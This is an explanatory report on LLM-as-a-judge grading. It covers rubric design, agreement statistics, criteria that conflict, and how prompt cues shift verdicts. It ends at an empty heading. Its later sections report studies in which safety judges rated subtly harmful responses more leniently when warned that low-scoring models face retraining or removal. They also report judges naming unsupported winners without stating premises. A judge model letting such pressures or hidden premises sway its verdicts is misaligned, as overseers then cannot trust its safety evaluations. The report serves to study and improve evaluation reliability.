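# Rubric Specificity and Implicit Cues in LLM Grading

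## How LLM judges use rubrics

An LLM judge is a language model that receives a piece of work and instructions, and returns a score or a verdict. The work may be another model's answer, a student's exam response, a computer program or the full record of what an AI agent did on a task. A rubric is the written standard the judge applies, and it can range from one question about overall quality to several dozen criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to educational measurement, where a rubric turns a grader's unstated sense of quality into criteria that other graders can apply and reproduce.

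Researchers and companies turned to LLM judges because human grading is expensive at scale and older automatic metrics handle open-ended writing poorly. But in an analysis of text-generation papers cited in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

One of the largest examples of rubric grading is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chat assistants, for which 262 physicians wrote rubrics covering 5,000 conversations. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 applies them, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark. OpenAI found that this grader matched doctors about as closely as doctors match one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its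 latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases, each with a physician-written rubric, and is one of the tests of healthcare AI used in *InclusionMed* (2026). In education, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had a judge mark college chemistry answers against yes-or-no criteria, and Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, did much the same with short science answers. Developers also use rubric verdicts as reward signals when training models.

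### What the judge receives and returns

A judge's prompt has up to five parts. The first is the system text, often a single line, which holds standing instructions from whoever runs the judge. Then come the task (the question or assignment), the rubric and the work being graded. The fifth part is surrounding context, which is anything else the pipeline leaves in the prompt, such as the name of the model that wrote the answer or a label from an earlier screening. This context can be there without anyone intending it to influence the grade. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounded but Not Immune* that the prompts of deployed judges usually already contain some of it.

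A grading prompt can leave out most of a rubric. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used "You are a helpful AI assistant" as its neutral system text. The message that followed contained a question, a response and instructions to return a verdict of SAFE or UNSAFE, a score from 1 to 5 and a one-sentence reason. It did not define "safe" or describe what a 3 looks like. Deng and colleagues also included a reference answer and the grading guidelines that came with their dataset.

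The judge returns a short piece of text that software can read, such as a field named "criteria_met" with the value true or false. Rao and Callison-Burch built Autorubric, an open-source grading framework that also allows a third verdict, "cannot assess", and requires an explanation with every verdict. They warn that such explanations are rationalisations after the fact and do not replace human review. Some judges also have tools. The judges that Brown and colleagues studied could run code, query databases and open files before returning a verdict.

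### One answer, graded three ways

Suppose that a person who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot, "can I take ibuprofen with a blood thinner?" The combination raises the risk of bleeding. The chatbot replies:

> Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, and taking it with a blood thinner may make you bruise more easily. Many people take paracetamol instead. A pharmacist can help if you have any concerns.

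*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three formats for grading an answer like this. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees the answer beside a second one and picks the better of the two, which doesn't show whether either is good enough to give a patient. Judges are also affected by which answer comes first, so Pombal and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and recorded a tie when the two runs picked different winners.

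In direct scoring, the judge sees one answer and scores it on a scale. The simplest instruction is "rate the quality from 1 to 5". This is a general quality judgement, because the prompt doesn't define quality. Two judges could follow this instruction correctly and still disagree. One might give the reply a 4 because it is accurate and calm and offers an alternative, while another might give it a 2 because it makes a serious danger sound cosmetic.

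A fuller version of the same scale describes each level:

- 5: states the bleeding risk, tells the reader to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking a dose, and names a safer painkiller
- 4: states the bleeding risk and does one of the other two
- 3: states the bleeding risk only
- 2: advises caution without stating the bleeding risk
- 1: presents the combination as safe

The reply names paracetamol but advises seeing a pharmacist only if readers already have concerns. It therefore scores a 4 if "bruise more easily" counts as stating the bleeding risk and a 2 if it does not. The two judges still disagree after being given the descriptions, but their disagreement can now be traced to how they read that phrase.

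The remaining format breaks the standard into separate items, each with a yes-or-no verdict. HealthBench uses this format. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each item has a criterion, a positive or negative number of points, and a mark for whether the response met the criterion. Such a rubric for the ibuprofen reply might look like this:

| Item | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
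| States that the combination raises bleeding risk | +5 | disputed |
| Tells the reader to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking a dose | +3 | not met |
| Names a safer painkiller | +2 | met |
| Presents the combination as safe | −5 | not met |

An aggregation rule then turns the verdicts into one score. Autorubric adds up the points for all the items met, including penalties, divides by the total of the positive points, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The reply scores 7/10 = 0.7 if the judge accepts the first item and 2/10 = 0.2 if it does not. Other rules are harsher. ClinConsensus has 30 criteria for each case and gives no credit to a response that falls below a threshold of 10.

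The judge can score rubric items one at a time or all together, and the choice affects the verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch send each criterion in a separate request so that the judge's impression of one quality doesn't influence its assessment of another. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that judges flagged fewer violations of a rule when it appeared in a full set of rules than when it appeared alone.

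### Specific, determinate and checkable

People often praise a rubric for being "clear" or "objective", and these words cover three properties that can come apart.

A criterion is specific if its wording alone makes clear which feature to look for and what counts as meeting it. For example, "States that the combination raises bleeding risk" is specific, unlike "rate the quality."

A criterion is determinate for a piece of work if its wording and the work together fix one correct verdict. If the chatbot had written "you are more likely to bleed", the only correct verdict on the first item in the table would be "met". The reply it did write mentions bruising instead, and for that reply the item has no single correct verdict. A bruise is bleeding under the skin, so one reader could say the reply states the risk in plain language, while another could object that it doesn't warn the patient about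 a bleeding stomach. The reply is a borderline item, close to the threshold between the two verdicts. Adding "a mention of bruising alone does not count" to the criterion would settle this case but leave others open. An unspecific instruction can also be determinate for some replies. "Rate the quality from 1 to 5" is very unspecific, but a reply that told the patient to double the dose and stop seeing the doctor would get a 1 under any sensible standard.

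A determinate criterion is checkable by a particular judge if that judge can establish the correct verdict with the evidence and tools it has. For example, the reply has 29 words, so it meets the criterion "contains fewer than 30 words". A judge that can run a word counter will find this, but one that only reads the text may well be off by one. A judge can also lack the necessary evidence. Whether a dosage claim agrees with the leaflet in the ibuprofen packet has a definite answer, but a judge without the leaflet can only guess or, if the format allows it, return "cannot assess".

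Pombal and colleagues turned the unit tests of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, into yes-or-no rubric items. Each item had a definite answer that could be found by running the program, but the judges had to work from the text in the prompt. On the same items, their accuracy ranged from 97% for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 46% for Google's Gemma 3 4B, one of the two smallest models.

### Implicit cues and the paired design

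An implicit cue is information in the prompt, other than the work's quality and the grading instructions, that can change the verdict. One example is a source label. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled answers as coming from a human, an expert, an LLM or an unknown source, regardless of who had written them. Another is a stated consequence. Gupta and colleagues added a warning to the system text that models with consistently low scores "will undergo mandatory retraining". A third is an earlier reviewer's opinion. Brown and colleagues told the judge that a domain expert had already looked at the work and confidently found some requirements unmet.

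Any of these could sit beside the ibuprofen reply without changing a word of it. The reviewer's opinion is the hardest of them to dismiss, because in ordinary life a competent colleague's view is evidence. Brown and colleagues dealt with this by always pointing the note against the verdict the judge had reached without it, so that wherever the judge had been right, the note was false. (Not every bias needs an added sentence. A judge can favour its own outputs, which is self-preference bias, with no label in sight.)

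Researchers test whether a cue affects grading with a paired design, in which the judge grades the same work twice, once with the cue and once without. Gupta and colleagues generated 1,520 responses and had three judges grade each one, unchanged, under four versions of the system text, for a total of 18,240 judgements. Because the judges grade the same responses under every version, differences in how hard the responses are to grade cannot explain a change in the grades.

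A model may by chance return different verdicts on identical prompts, so Brown and colleagues judged each item three times in each condition and took the majority verdict. When they varied the wording of the cue, they also tested a placebo note of the same length to separate the effect of the cue's content from the effect of adding any text.

This design would not catch a useless judge that gave every reply a 3, because cues would never change its scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore set two conditions for a valid judge: its verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and it must change when a small edit alters that quality. For the ibuprofen reply, deleting the clause about bruising should change any "met" on the first item to "not met".

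### Measuring shifts and agreement

The verdict shift is the rate of a given verdict with the cue minus the rate without it, in percentage points. In one comparison by Gupta and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model marked 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful responses as unsafe under the neutral prompt. With an added statement that high-scoring models would go out to millions of users, the model marked 23.3% as unsafe, so the verdict shift is 23.3 − 33.1 = −9.8 points.

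The verdict shift is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions cancel. If a cue turns 10 of 100 verdicts from safe to unsafe and another 10 from unsafe to safe, the verdict shift is zero although 20 verdicts changed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report a switch rate, the share of items whose verdict changes at all, which would be 20% here. Marioriyad and colleagues use the similar name "verdict shift rate" for a different measure. They put one label on each of two competing answers, swap the labels and look at how the judge's choices change. Both conditions contain a cue and there is no unlabelled baseline, so their percentages are not comparable with a shift between cue and no cue.

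Telling whether a cue made the judge worse requires the correct verdicts from another source, such as a program that inspects the finished task, because a shift or a switch alone is not enough evidence. A harmful flip is a verdict that was correct without the cue and becomes wrong with it. Brown and colleagues calculate the harmful flip rate by dividing the number of harmful flips by the number of verdicts that were correct without the cue. Suppose a judge is right about 80 of 100 replies without the cue. If the cue makes 12 of those 80 verdicts wrong, the harmful flip rate is 12/80 = 15%. If it also corrects 6 of the 20 wrong verdicts, the helpful flip rate is 6/20 = 30%. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 74%, even though 18 verdicts changed.

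Two graders who say "met" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>), where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of matching verdicts and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two judges each mark 80 of 100 replies as "met", with 70 in common, and also agree on 10 that are "not met". They match on 80% of replies. Chance would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. Rao and Callison-Burch found that two judges matched on 78.5% of verdicts about AI research reports, with a kappa of only 0.53.

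Krippendorff's alpha has the same purpose but works with more than two graders, and on a numerical scale it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so if observed disagreement is 0.2 and expected disagreement is 0.5, alpha is 0.6. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had people rate sentences from 1 to 7, alpha was 0.86 for how positive the sentences were and 0.68 for how toxic.

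Both statistics can describe inter-judge agreement (between LLM judges) or human agreement (between a judge and people), and a figure's meaning depends on which it describes. Toxicity judges in the same experiment reached an alpha above 0.9 against the human scores, compared with 0.68 among the people themselves. Each human score was an average over 15 raters, which smooths out much of the individual variation, so the higher alpha does not make the models better raters than people. High agreement can also come from shared shortcuts. On five public datasets, Chen and colleagues found that models reading only the surface form of the text reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels.

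## What a rubric leaves undecided

A judge asked only to rate the quality of the ibuprofen reply has to supply its own standard. A longer rubric provides more of that standard, but gaps remain wherever it uses a term without a fixed meaning, omits a quality that matters, or lists criteria that favour different replies without a rule for weighing them.

### Terms without a fixed meaning

Suppose a rubric for the ibuprofen reply contains the criterion "the reply is safe" but doesn't define "safe". If the word means that the reply contains no dangerous advice, the reply passes, because it never recommends taking the two drugs together. If it means that people who read the reply will avoid the danger, the reply may well fail, because it gives someone who doesn't mind a few bruises no reason to stop.

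*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls a term ambiguous when it has several separate meanings and vague when it has one meaning with a fuzzy boundary. "Harmful" is ambiguous because harm can be physical, emotional or reputational. "Tall" is vague because no particular height makes a person tall. Many terms are both. A rubric that defines a safe reply as one that makes readers unlikely to combine the drugs removes the ambiguity, but the judge must still decide how unlikely is enough and whether mentioning paracetamol meets that threshold.

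They call it ambiguity collapse when a model processes a term with several legitimate interpretations and returns only one, bypassing the debate people would normally have about its meaning. One of their examples is a detailed rubric that OpenAI wrote for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. The judge has to flag faults such as asymmetric coverage, but the rubric relies on terms like "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which different political traditions understand differently. The judge has to apply one interpretation to produce a bias score, and the score doesn't show which one it used.

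Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one interpretation to be useful, as people and institutions do all the time. They object that models, unlike courts, apply their interpretations at enormous scale without giving reasons or allowing appeals. Their argument is conceptual and includes no new measurements, but it draws on an experiment by He and colleagues, who had a panel of judge models apply the written principles that Anthropic uses in training. The judges disagreed about what counted as humanity's benefit in 85% of scenarios. He and colleagues proposed tightening the wording until the disagreement went away. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that reasonable people also disagree about what benefits humanity, and that a unanimous panel might be more worrying because it would hide the choice of interpretation. If they are right, high agreement among judges is weak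 evidence that a criterion is determinate, because the judges may simply share a default reading.

Human graders face the same gap. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached the correct conclusion and correctly argued the relevant good-faith exception, but did not cite the section of the law containing it. The marking scheme sorted answers into tiers by whether the conclusion was correct and how good the reasoning was. One examiner treated the missing citation as decisive, put the reasoning in the "unusable" tier and gave the answer a 1. Two others considered the reasoning good and gave it a 7 and an 8. Three LLM judges all rated the reasoning "acceptable", just below those two examiners' ratings. This is only one answer, but the tier descriptions evidently did not settle whether reasoning can be good without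 the section number, and the LLM scores alone would not have revealed the disagreement.

The format of the verdict can further hide the problem. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) contrasts forced choice, in which a rater selects one option, with a response set, in which the rater marks every defensible option. Forced choice captures less information when the task is underspecified. On the bleeding-risk item, a forced-choice judge has to return "met" or "not met" for the reply that mentions only bruising. With a response set, it could return both, and the rubric writer would learn that the criterion needs another sentence.

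### Qualities the rubric never mentions

The four-item rubric for the ibuprofen reply has no item on what readers should do if they have already taken a tablet. Because the score is the sum of the listed items, a reply gets the same score whether or not it includes this advice, and the judge cannot correct for the rubric's omission. A rubric that ends in an overall verdict gives the judge more freedom, but its wording still gives no basis for deciding whether the missing advice should count against the reply, so one judge may penalize it while another ignores it.

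In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) measured how much a rubric can miss when a language model writes it. They took due diligence tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work in which each task has a rubric written by hand. Due diligence is the checking of documents before a company makes a purchase or signs a major contract. They developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others, each with 58 to 73 expert criteria. One criterion required the executive summary to include the total contract value of $43.2 million.

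Their system used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search the documents in several ways. One process went through the contracts provision by provision, another followed names from document to document, a third started from stated facts, and a fourth proposed criteria freely. A final process restored details such as dates and amounts. Together, these processes produced between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task. An LLM then checked each expert criterion for an equivalent among the candidates and found one for 87.6% of them on average.

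A list of 400 criteria is too long for practical use, so the system ranked the candidates and kept the top 60, which covered only 34.9% of the expert criteria. To test whether 60 was too few, Karkehabadi and colleagues also chose 60 candidates with the expert rubric in view, each time adding the one that covered the most expert criteria still missing. This selection covered the full 87.6%. They call the difference of 52.7 percentage points the coverage-selection gap, which is the share of expert criteria that the system found but ranked too low to keep.

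The ranking failed because it rewarded repetition. It scored each candidate by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool, so points that the model had generated many times ranked highest. Several versions of one point could then fill several places in the rubric while covering a single expert criterion. In the ibuprofen case, if the pool contained twenty versions of "mentions bleeding" and one item about a tablet already taken, this method would tend to keep the bleeding items and drop the one about the tablet.

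Generating more candidates in the same way added at most 1.5 points of coverage, while each new way of searching the documents added 6 to 10. Different generators also missed different criteria. On the two tasks that allowed the comparison, a rubric the model wrote in a single call covered 82.9% of the expert criteria and the multi-process pool covered 89.5%, but the two combined covered 93.4%. Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics reports a related finding from a study called GER-Eval, that rubrics written by one model are consistent with each other but diverge from those written by other models.

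The figure of 52.7 points comes from one ranking method on four tasks, and a better method would presumably lose less. The same model wrote the candidates and decided which ones matched, with no human check. The study still shows that a rubric of 60 specific criteria can omit most of what an expert would look for. It doesn't show how a judge handles an omission, because it measured rubrics, not grades.

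Some omissions are also harmless. *Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating and refining rubrics, starts with a response written to satisfy the current rubric. A reviewer lists what the response still lacks, and the valid complaints become new criteria. The method's instructions exclude any point that matters only for the approach that response took. An expert must consider a response incomplete without the point, whichever valid approach it takes.

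### Criteria that conflict

Suppose a second chatbot answers the ibuprofen question with one sentence: "Taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding." It states the risk but names no safer painkiller. The original reply names one but, on the stricter reading, doesn't state the risk. Neither tells the reader to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking a dose. With the rubric's points, the new reply scores 5/10 and the original scores 2/10. If the author deletes the points and keeps the criteria, the verdict on each criterion stays the same, but the rubric no longer determines which reply is better.

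Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give a formal test for whether a rubric settles such a comparison. For each criterion *k*, they record a difference *x<sub>k</sub>* between Response A and Response B, which is positive if A does better, negative if B does better and zero if they are equal. A weighting *w* gives each criterion a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. The utility difference under that weighting is

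*w · x* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>d</sub>x<sub>d</sub>*

where *d* is the number of criteria. A wins under *w* if the result is positive, and B wins if it is negative.

A rubric may restrict the weights, for example by requiring accuracy to count at least as much as tone. The admissible weightings are all those that obey its restrictions:

*W* = { *w* : every *w<sub>k</sub>* ≥ 0, the weights sum to 1, and *Mw* ≤ *b* }

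Here *Mw* ≤ *b* stands for the rubric's own restrictions, written as linear inequalities. The possible utility differences then form an interval:

[ min *w · x*, max *w · x* ], taken over all *w* in *W*

The rubric determines a winner only if every admissible weighting favours the same response. That response is A if this whole interval is above zero, and B if it is all below zero.

Pan and colleagues illustrate this with the question "How can I get to campus?" Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Response B makes one short recommendation.

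| Criterion | Response ahead | Difference | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers two ways to travel | A | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Says something about the cost | A | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Commits to a single option | B | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Stays within 12 words | B | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The first weighting gives 0.35 + 0.35 − 0.15 − 0.15 = +0.4, so A wins. The second gives 0.15 + 0.15 − 0.35 − 0.35 = −0.4, so B wins. The rubric allows both weightings and everything between them, so the interval runs from −0.4 to +0.4 and the rubric supports neither response. Equal weights give zero, which is a tie.

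For the two ibuprofen replies, the scores of the original reply (A) minus those of the new one are −1 on bleeding risk, 0 on consultation and +1 on safer painkiller. If the rubric allows any weighting, the interval for the weighted difference runs from −1 to +1. The rubric's points fix the weighting at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which gives −0.3 and a win for the new reply. An author can also settle this case without a full set of points, by requiring only that the bleeding item outweigh the painkiller item by at least 0.1. The interval then runs from −1 to −0.1, so every admissible weighting favours the new reply. Narrowing the set of weightings can produce a supported winner where there was none, but it can't reverse an existing one.

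If weights can be zero, a response that is better on one criterion and equal on the rest oddly has no support under this definition, because a weighting that gives that criterion zero makes the two responses tie. Rubric writers can avoid this by setting a minimum weight above zero or by adopting the strict Pareto rule, under which a response wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The formula also assumes that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another, so a veto, such as failing any reply that presents the combination as safe, needs a separate rule.

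Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge picks a winner without stating the extra premise that the choice depends on. The term describes only the verdict, not the model's reasoning or intentions.

### How often judges fill the gap

To measure this, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, a set of simple computer-generated tasks such as comparing two numbers or converting units. Each response passes or fails five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In one pair of responses, both correctly identify 66 as larger than 11. Response A includes both required supporting facts but exceeds the word limit, while Response B meets the limit but omits one fact.

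The main test contained 4,200 pairs. In 2,566 of them, one response was better on some criteria and worse on none. In 289, the responses were equal on every criterion. The other 1,345 were conflicts, in which each response was better on at least one criterion. The judges saw only a list of which response was ahead on each criterion, not the responses themselves. They were given the strict Pareto rule and told to return "underdetermined" for every conflict, without inventing weights or priorities or choosing the response that was ahead on most criteria.

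Six open-weight models, running without a reasoning mode, still named winners in some of the conflicts, from 9% for Mistral Small 24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B. All six answered every one of the other 2,855 pairs correctly, so they had not misunderstood the lists in general.

Pan and colleagues then swapped the two responses and ran the test again. In 577 cases across the six models, the judge picked the same response both times, and it was always the one ahead on more criteria, as the forbidden majority rule would predict. No model made these stable choices in more than about 13% of conflicts, and Mistral made none. Most of the other unsupported verdicts appeared in only one of the two orders or switched to the other response after the swap, so the majority rule doesn't explain everything the judges did.

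Most graders in practice are not told to defer. When Pan and colleagues showed the same six models the actual responses and asked which was better overall, with ties allowed, the models named a winner in 97% to 100% of 849 conflicts. These were hard cases, with no supported winner even if correctness counts at least as much as completeness and completeness at least as much as everything else. The models could return only a verdict, so they could not state a premise for it.

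### Why better reasoning does not supply the trade-off

Reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before answering, almost eliminated the rule-breaking. Pan and colleagues tested three open-weight models on every possible combination of results for five criteria. With reasoning on, the models named an unsupported winner in 2 of 9,720 judgements of conflicts, compared with 2,075 times with reasoning off. In one of the two errors, the model overlooked an entry in the list. In the other, the model noted a four-to-one conflict but still returned the majority's choice.

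These judges had exact criterion scores and an explicit rule. A further experiment gave OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-6.1 Sol the text of the responses. It presented 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for a total of 400 presentations. With the Pareto rule in the prompt, the model named no winners. When the prompt left the trade-off unspecified and allowed an explanation, the model named a winner in 176 presentations, although its own criterion scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 of those 176, or 29.8% of all 400, it stated no premise that would justify the choice. Both the instruction and the output format changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the rule.

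GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 5% of presentations where each response was ahead on one criterion, 66% where one response was ahead on two criteria and the other on one, and 96% where the split was four to one. When the split was uneven and it named a winner, it always chose the response ahead on more criteria, so it was not choosing at random.

If a rubric's author lists criteria without weights and means them to count equally, which seems a sensible convention, the verdicts are correct and the only fault is that the rubric doesn't state the assumption. But people don't reliably follow this convention. Pan and colleagues examined 23 pairs of responses from MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences. In each pair, four raters all agreed on which response was better on each of three criteria (helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness), but the criteria conflicted. In seven of the 23 pairs,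 raters still chose opposite winners overall.

A more capable judge can score each criterion more accurately, avoid arithmetic mistakes and notice that a conflict exists. In the travel example, it would still arrive at an interval from −0.4 to +0.4, because both weightings are consistent with everything in the prompt. Neither the responses nor the criteria show how much the author values a choice of options compared with brevity. If the person asking has mentioned being short of money, for instance, the judge could reasonably give more weight to cost, but it would be adding a premise that may be wrong and that it should declare. On the MultiPref responses, GPT-6.1 Sol stated its reason for the trade-off in 29 of the 36 cases where it reported a conflict and still named a winner. The absence of such reasons on TradeoffBench may therefore be partly due to the artificial tasks.

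An explicit rule doesn't guarantee the right winner either, because the judge may score the criteria differently from people. With the Pareto rule in the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations of the 23 conflicting pairs. It followed the rule in all 16, but its own scores showed no conflict where four people had agreed there was one. People also score the criteria differently from one another. When Pan and colleagues applied the Pareto rule to a rater's own criterion scores, the result contradicted that rater's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 comparisons, compared with 780 when they used the average scores of three other raters.

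A verdict can lack the rubric's support without having been changed by a cue. A judge that always sided with the majority of criteria would often name winners that the rubric doesn't support, but a source label or a warning about consequences would never change its answer, so its verdict shift would be zero. Still, when the rubric leaves a comparison open, something irrelevant can decide it. The main TradeoffBench test varied only one irrelevant feature, the order of the two responses, and in 766 of the 1,345 conflicts GLM-4-9B picked whichever response was labeled A, both before and after the swap. Testing whether a stated consequence has a similar effect requires the paired design.

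## How cues in the prompt shift a verdict

The effect of a cue depends partly on how close the work already is to the judge's threshold. A weak cue might decide whether the ibuprofen reply that mentions only bruising passes the bleeding-risk item, but a reply that told the patient to double the dose would need a much stronger cue to pass.

### A threshold model

A simple formula shows how these factors interact. It is an illustration, and it doesn't claim to describe what happens inside a language model. Suppose a judge passes a piece of work whenever its impression of the quality is above some threshold, and this impression varies at random around a typical value. The chance of a pass is then

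P(pass) = Φ((*q* + *βc* − *t*) / *σ*)

where *q* is the quality the judge typically perceives, *t* is the threshold, *c* is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent, *β* is the weight of the cue, and *σ* is the size of the random variation. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the number in brackets into a probability: 50% for 0, 84% for 1 and 98% for 2.

With *β* = 0.25, the formula gives these results:

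| Distance above threshold (*q* − *t*) | Random variation (*σ*) | Pass rate without cue | Pass rate with cue | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (borderline) | 1 | 50.0% | 59.9% | +9.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 84.1% | 89.4% | +5.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 97.7% | 98.8% | +1.1 |
| 0 (borderline) | 0.5 | 50.0% | 69.1% | +19.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 97.7% | 99.4% | +1.7 |

The last two rows describe a judge with half the random variation. The cue affects this judge's verdicts much less when the work is one unit from the threshold, but almost twice as much when the work is at the threshold. Work at the threshold favors neither verdict, so with less random variation, the cue determines the verdict more often.

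A specific criterion can help in two ways. It can lower *β* by giving the judge something definite to look for. If *β* falls from 0.25 to 0.1, the cue shifts a borderline reply's chance of passing by 4.0 percentage points instead of 9.9. It can also move the reply away from the threshold. Adding "a mention of bruising alone does not count" might put the bruising reply two units below the threshold, where the cue would raise its chance of passing only from 2.3% to 4.0%, even with *β* still at 0.25. A change that makes the judge more consistent but does neither doesn't protect borderline replies from the cue.

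In the formula, raising *q* has the same effect as lowering *t*, so pass rates alone can't show whether a cue made the work look better or made the judge less strict.

### Messages about consequences

Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of three messages: the retraining warning, the message that high-scoring models would reach millions of users, and a warning that models with low safety scores would be permanently removed from service. The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

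The responses came from two sets of safety tests, HarmBench and WildGuard, and from MT-Bench, a set of 80 ordinary questions. They were split equally among good answers, subtly harmful or misleading ones, refusals and openly harmful ones. Gupta and colleagues expected the judges to be least certain about the subtly harmful or misleading answers, which might, for example, accurately describe a dangerous chemical reaction but leave out the safety advice.

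The table gives the share of subtly harmful responses that each judge called unsafe under the neutral prompt, and the change in points with each message:

| Judge | Test set | Neutral prompt | Retraining | Removal | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | HarmBench | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | HarmBench | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | HarmBench | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |
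| Qwen2.5-72B | WildGuard | 41.3% | 0.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | WildGuard | 34.9% | −1.5 | −6.5 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | WildGuard | 43.3% | −2.7 | −3.3 | −4.0 |

Gupta and colleagues predicted that the two warnings would make the judges more lenient and the deployment message would make them stricter. On HarmBench, all three messages made the judges more lenient with these responses. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on human approval inclines models to avoid conflict in any high-stakes evaluation, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

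Some of the results fit the threshold model well. On HarmBench, the retraining warning lowered Qwen's unsafe rate for subtly harmful responses from 38.7% to 32.7%, which implies a *β*/*σ* of about 0.16. If the warning had the same weight for every response, and responses of the same kind were all equally far from the threshold, the rate should fall by 1.6 points for openly harmful responses (from 96.0%) and by 2.5 points for good ones (from 10.0%). It actually fell by 1.3 and 2.7 points. The fall for good responses was an improvement, since Qwen should not have called any of them unsafe. The results for the removal warning fit less well. It lowered the rate for openly harmful responses by 4.0 points, while the threshold model predicts about 1.4, but the difference is only four of 150 responses.

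### How consistent the leniency is

Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons on the two safety sets went in the lenient direction, a count that includes comparisons where the rate didn't change. The figures in their appendix give a different count. The unsafe rate fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. On HarmBench, it fell in 30, stayed the same in 3 and rose in 3. On WildGuard, it fell in 16, stayed the same in 7 and rose in 13, which is close to an even split between leniency and strictness.

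Gupta and colleagues also overstate the effect in their printed averages. For each judge and message, they report the average shift across both safety sets, with values from −2.2 to −3.5 points. Recalculating these averages from the appendix gives a range of −0.3 to −2.6. All three printed averages for Qwen match its HarmBench results alone. Across all judges, messages and kinds of response, the average shift is −2.7 points on HarmBench and −0.5 on WildGuard.

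The paper's significance test treats the 72 comparisons as independent. But the three messages for each judge and kind of response are all compared with the same baseline run. If that run had an unusually high unsafe rate by chance, the judge would look more lenient in all three comparisons.

The unexpected leniency under the deployment message is particularly uncertain. With this message, DeepSeek-R1 showed its largest shift on HarmBench, −9.8 points, but on WildGuard it called more responses unsafe in all four categories, including the good answers.

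Random variation could explain part of such differences. Each HarmBench comparison involved about 150 responses, so a shift of 9.8 points is a net change of about 15 verdicts. Gupta and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of 0.6, which makes its word choices partly random, and they didn't repeat the neutral condition to measure how much its verdicts varied without a cue. They ran the other two judges at temperature 0, which removes most of this randomness. Those judges also became more lenient on subtly harmful HarmBench responses, so the direction of that result doesn't depend on DeepSeek-R1.

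There was also no placebo message. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran both kinds of control on other judges, which read a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then returned a verdict of safe or unsafe. When they repeated identical prompts at temperature 0, the verdicts differed in between 0.7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 6.8% (GPT-5.4-mini) of paired runs, depending on the judge.

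They then added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini again changed the most verdicts, but much of this may be the same variation that appeared between identical runs. If official-sounding text also made Gupta and colleagues' judges stricter, the consequences themselves would have caused more leniency than the experiment measured. The models and prompts are too different to know whether it did.

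### A question that did not fit

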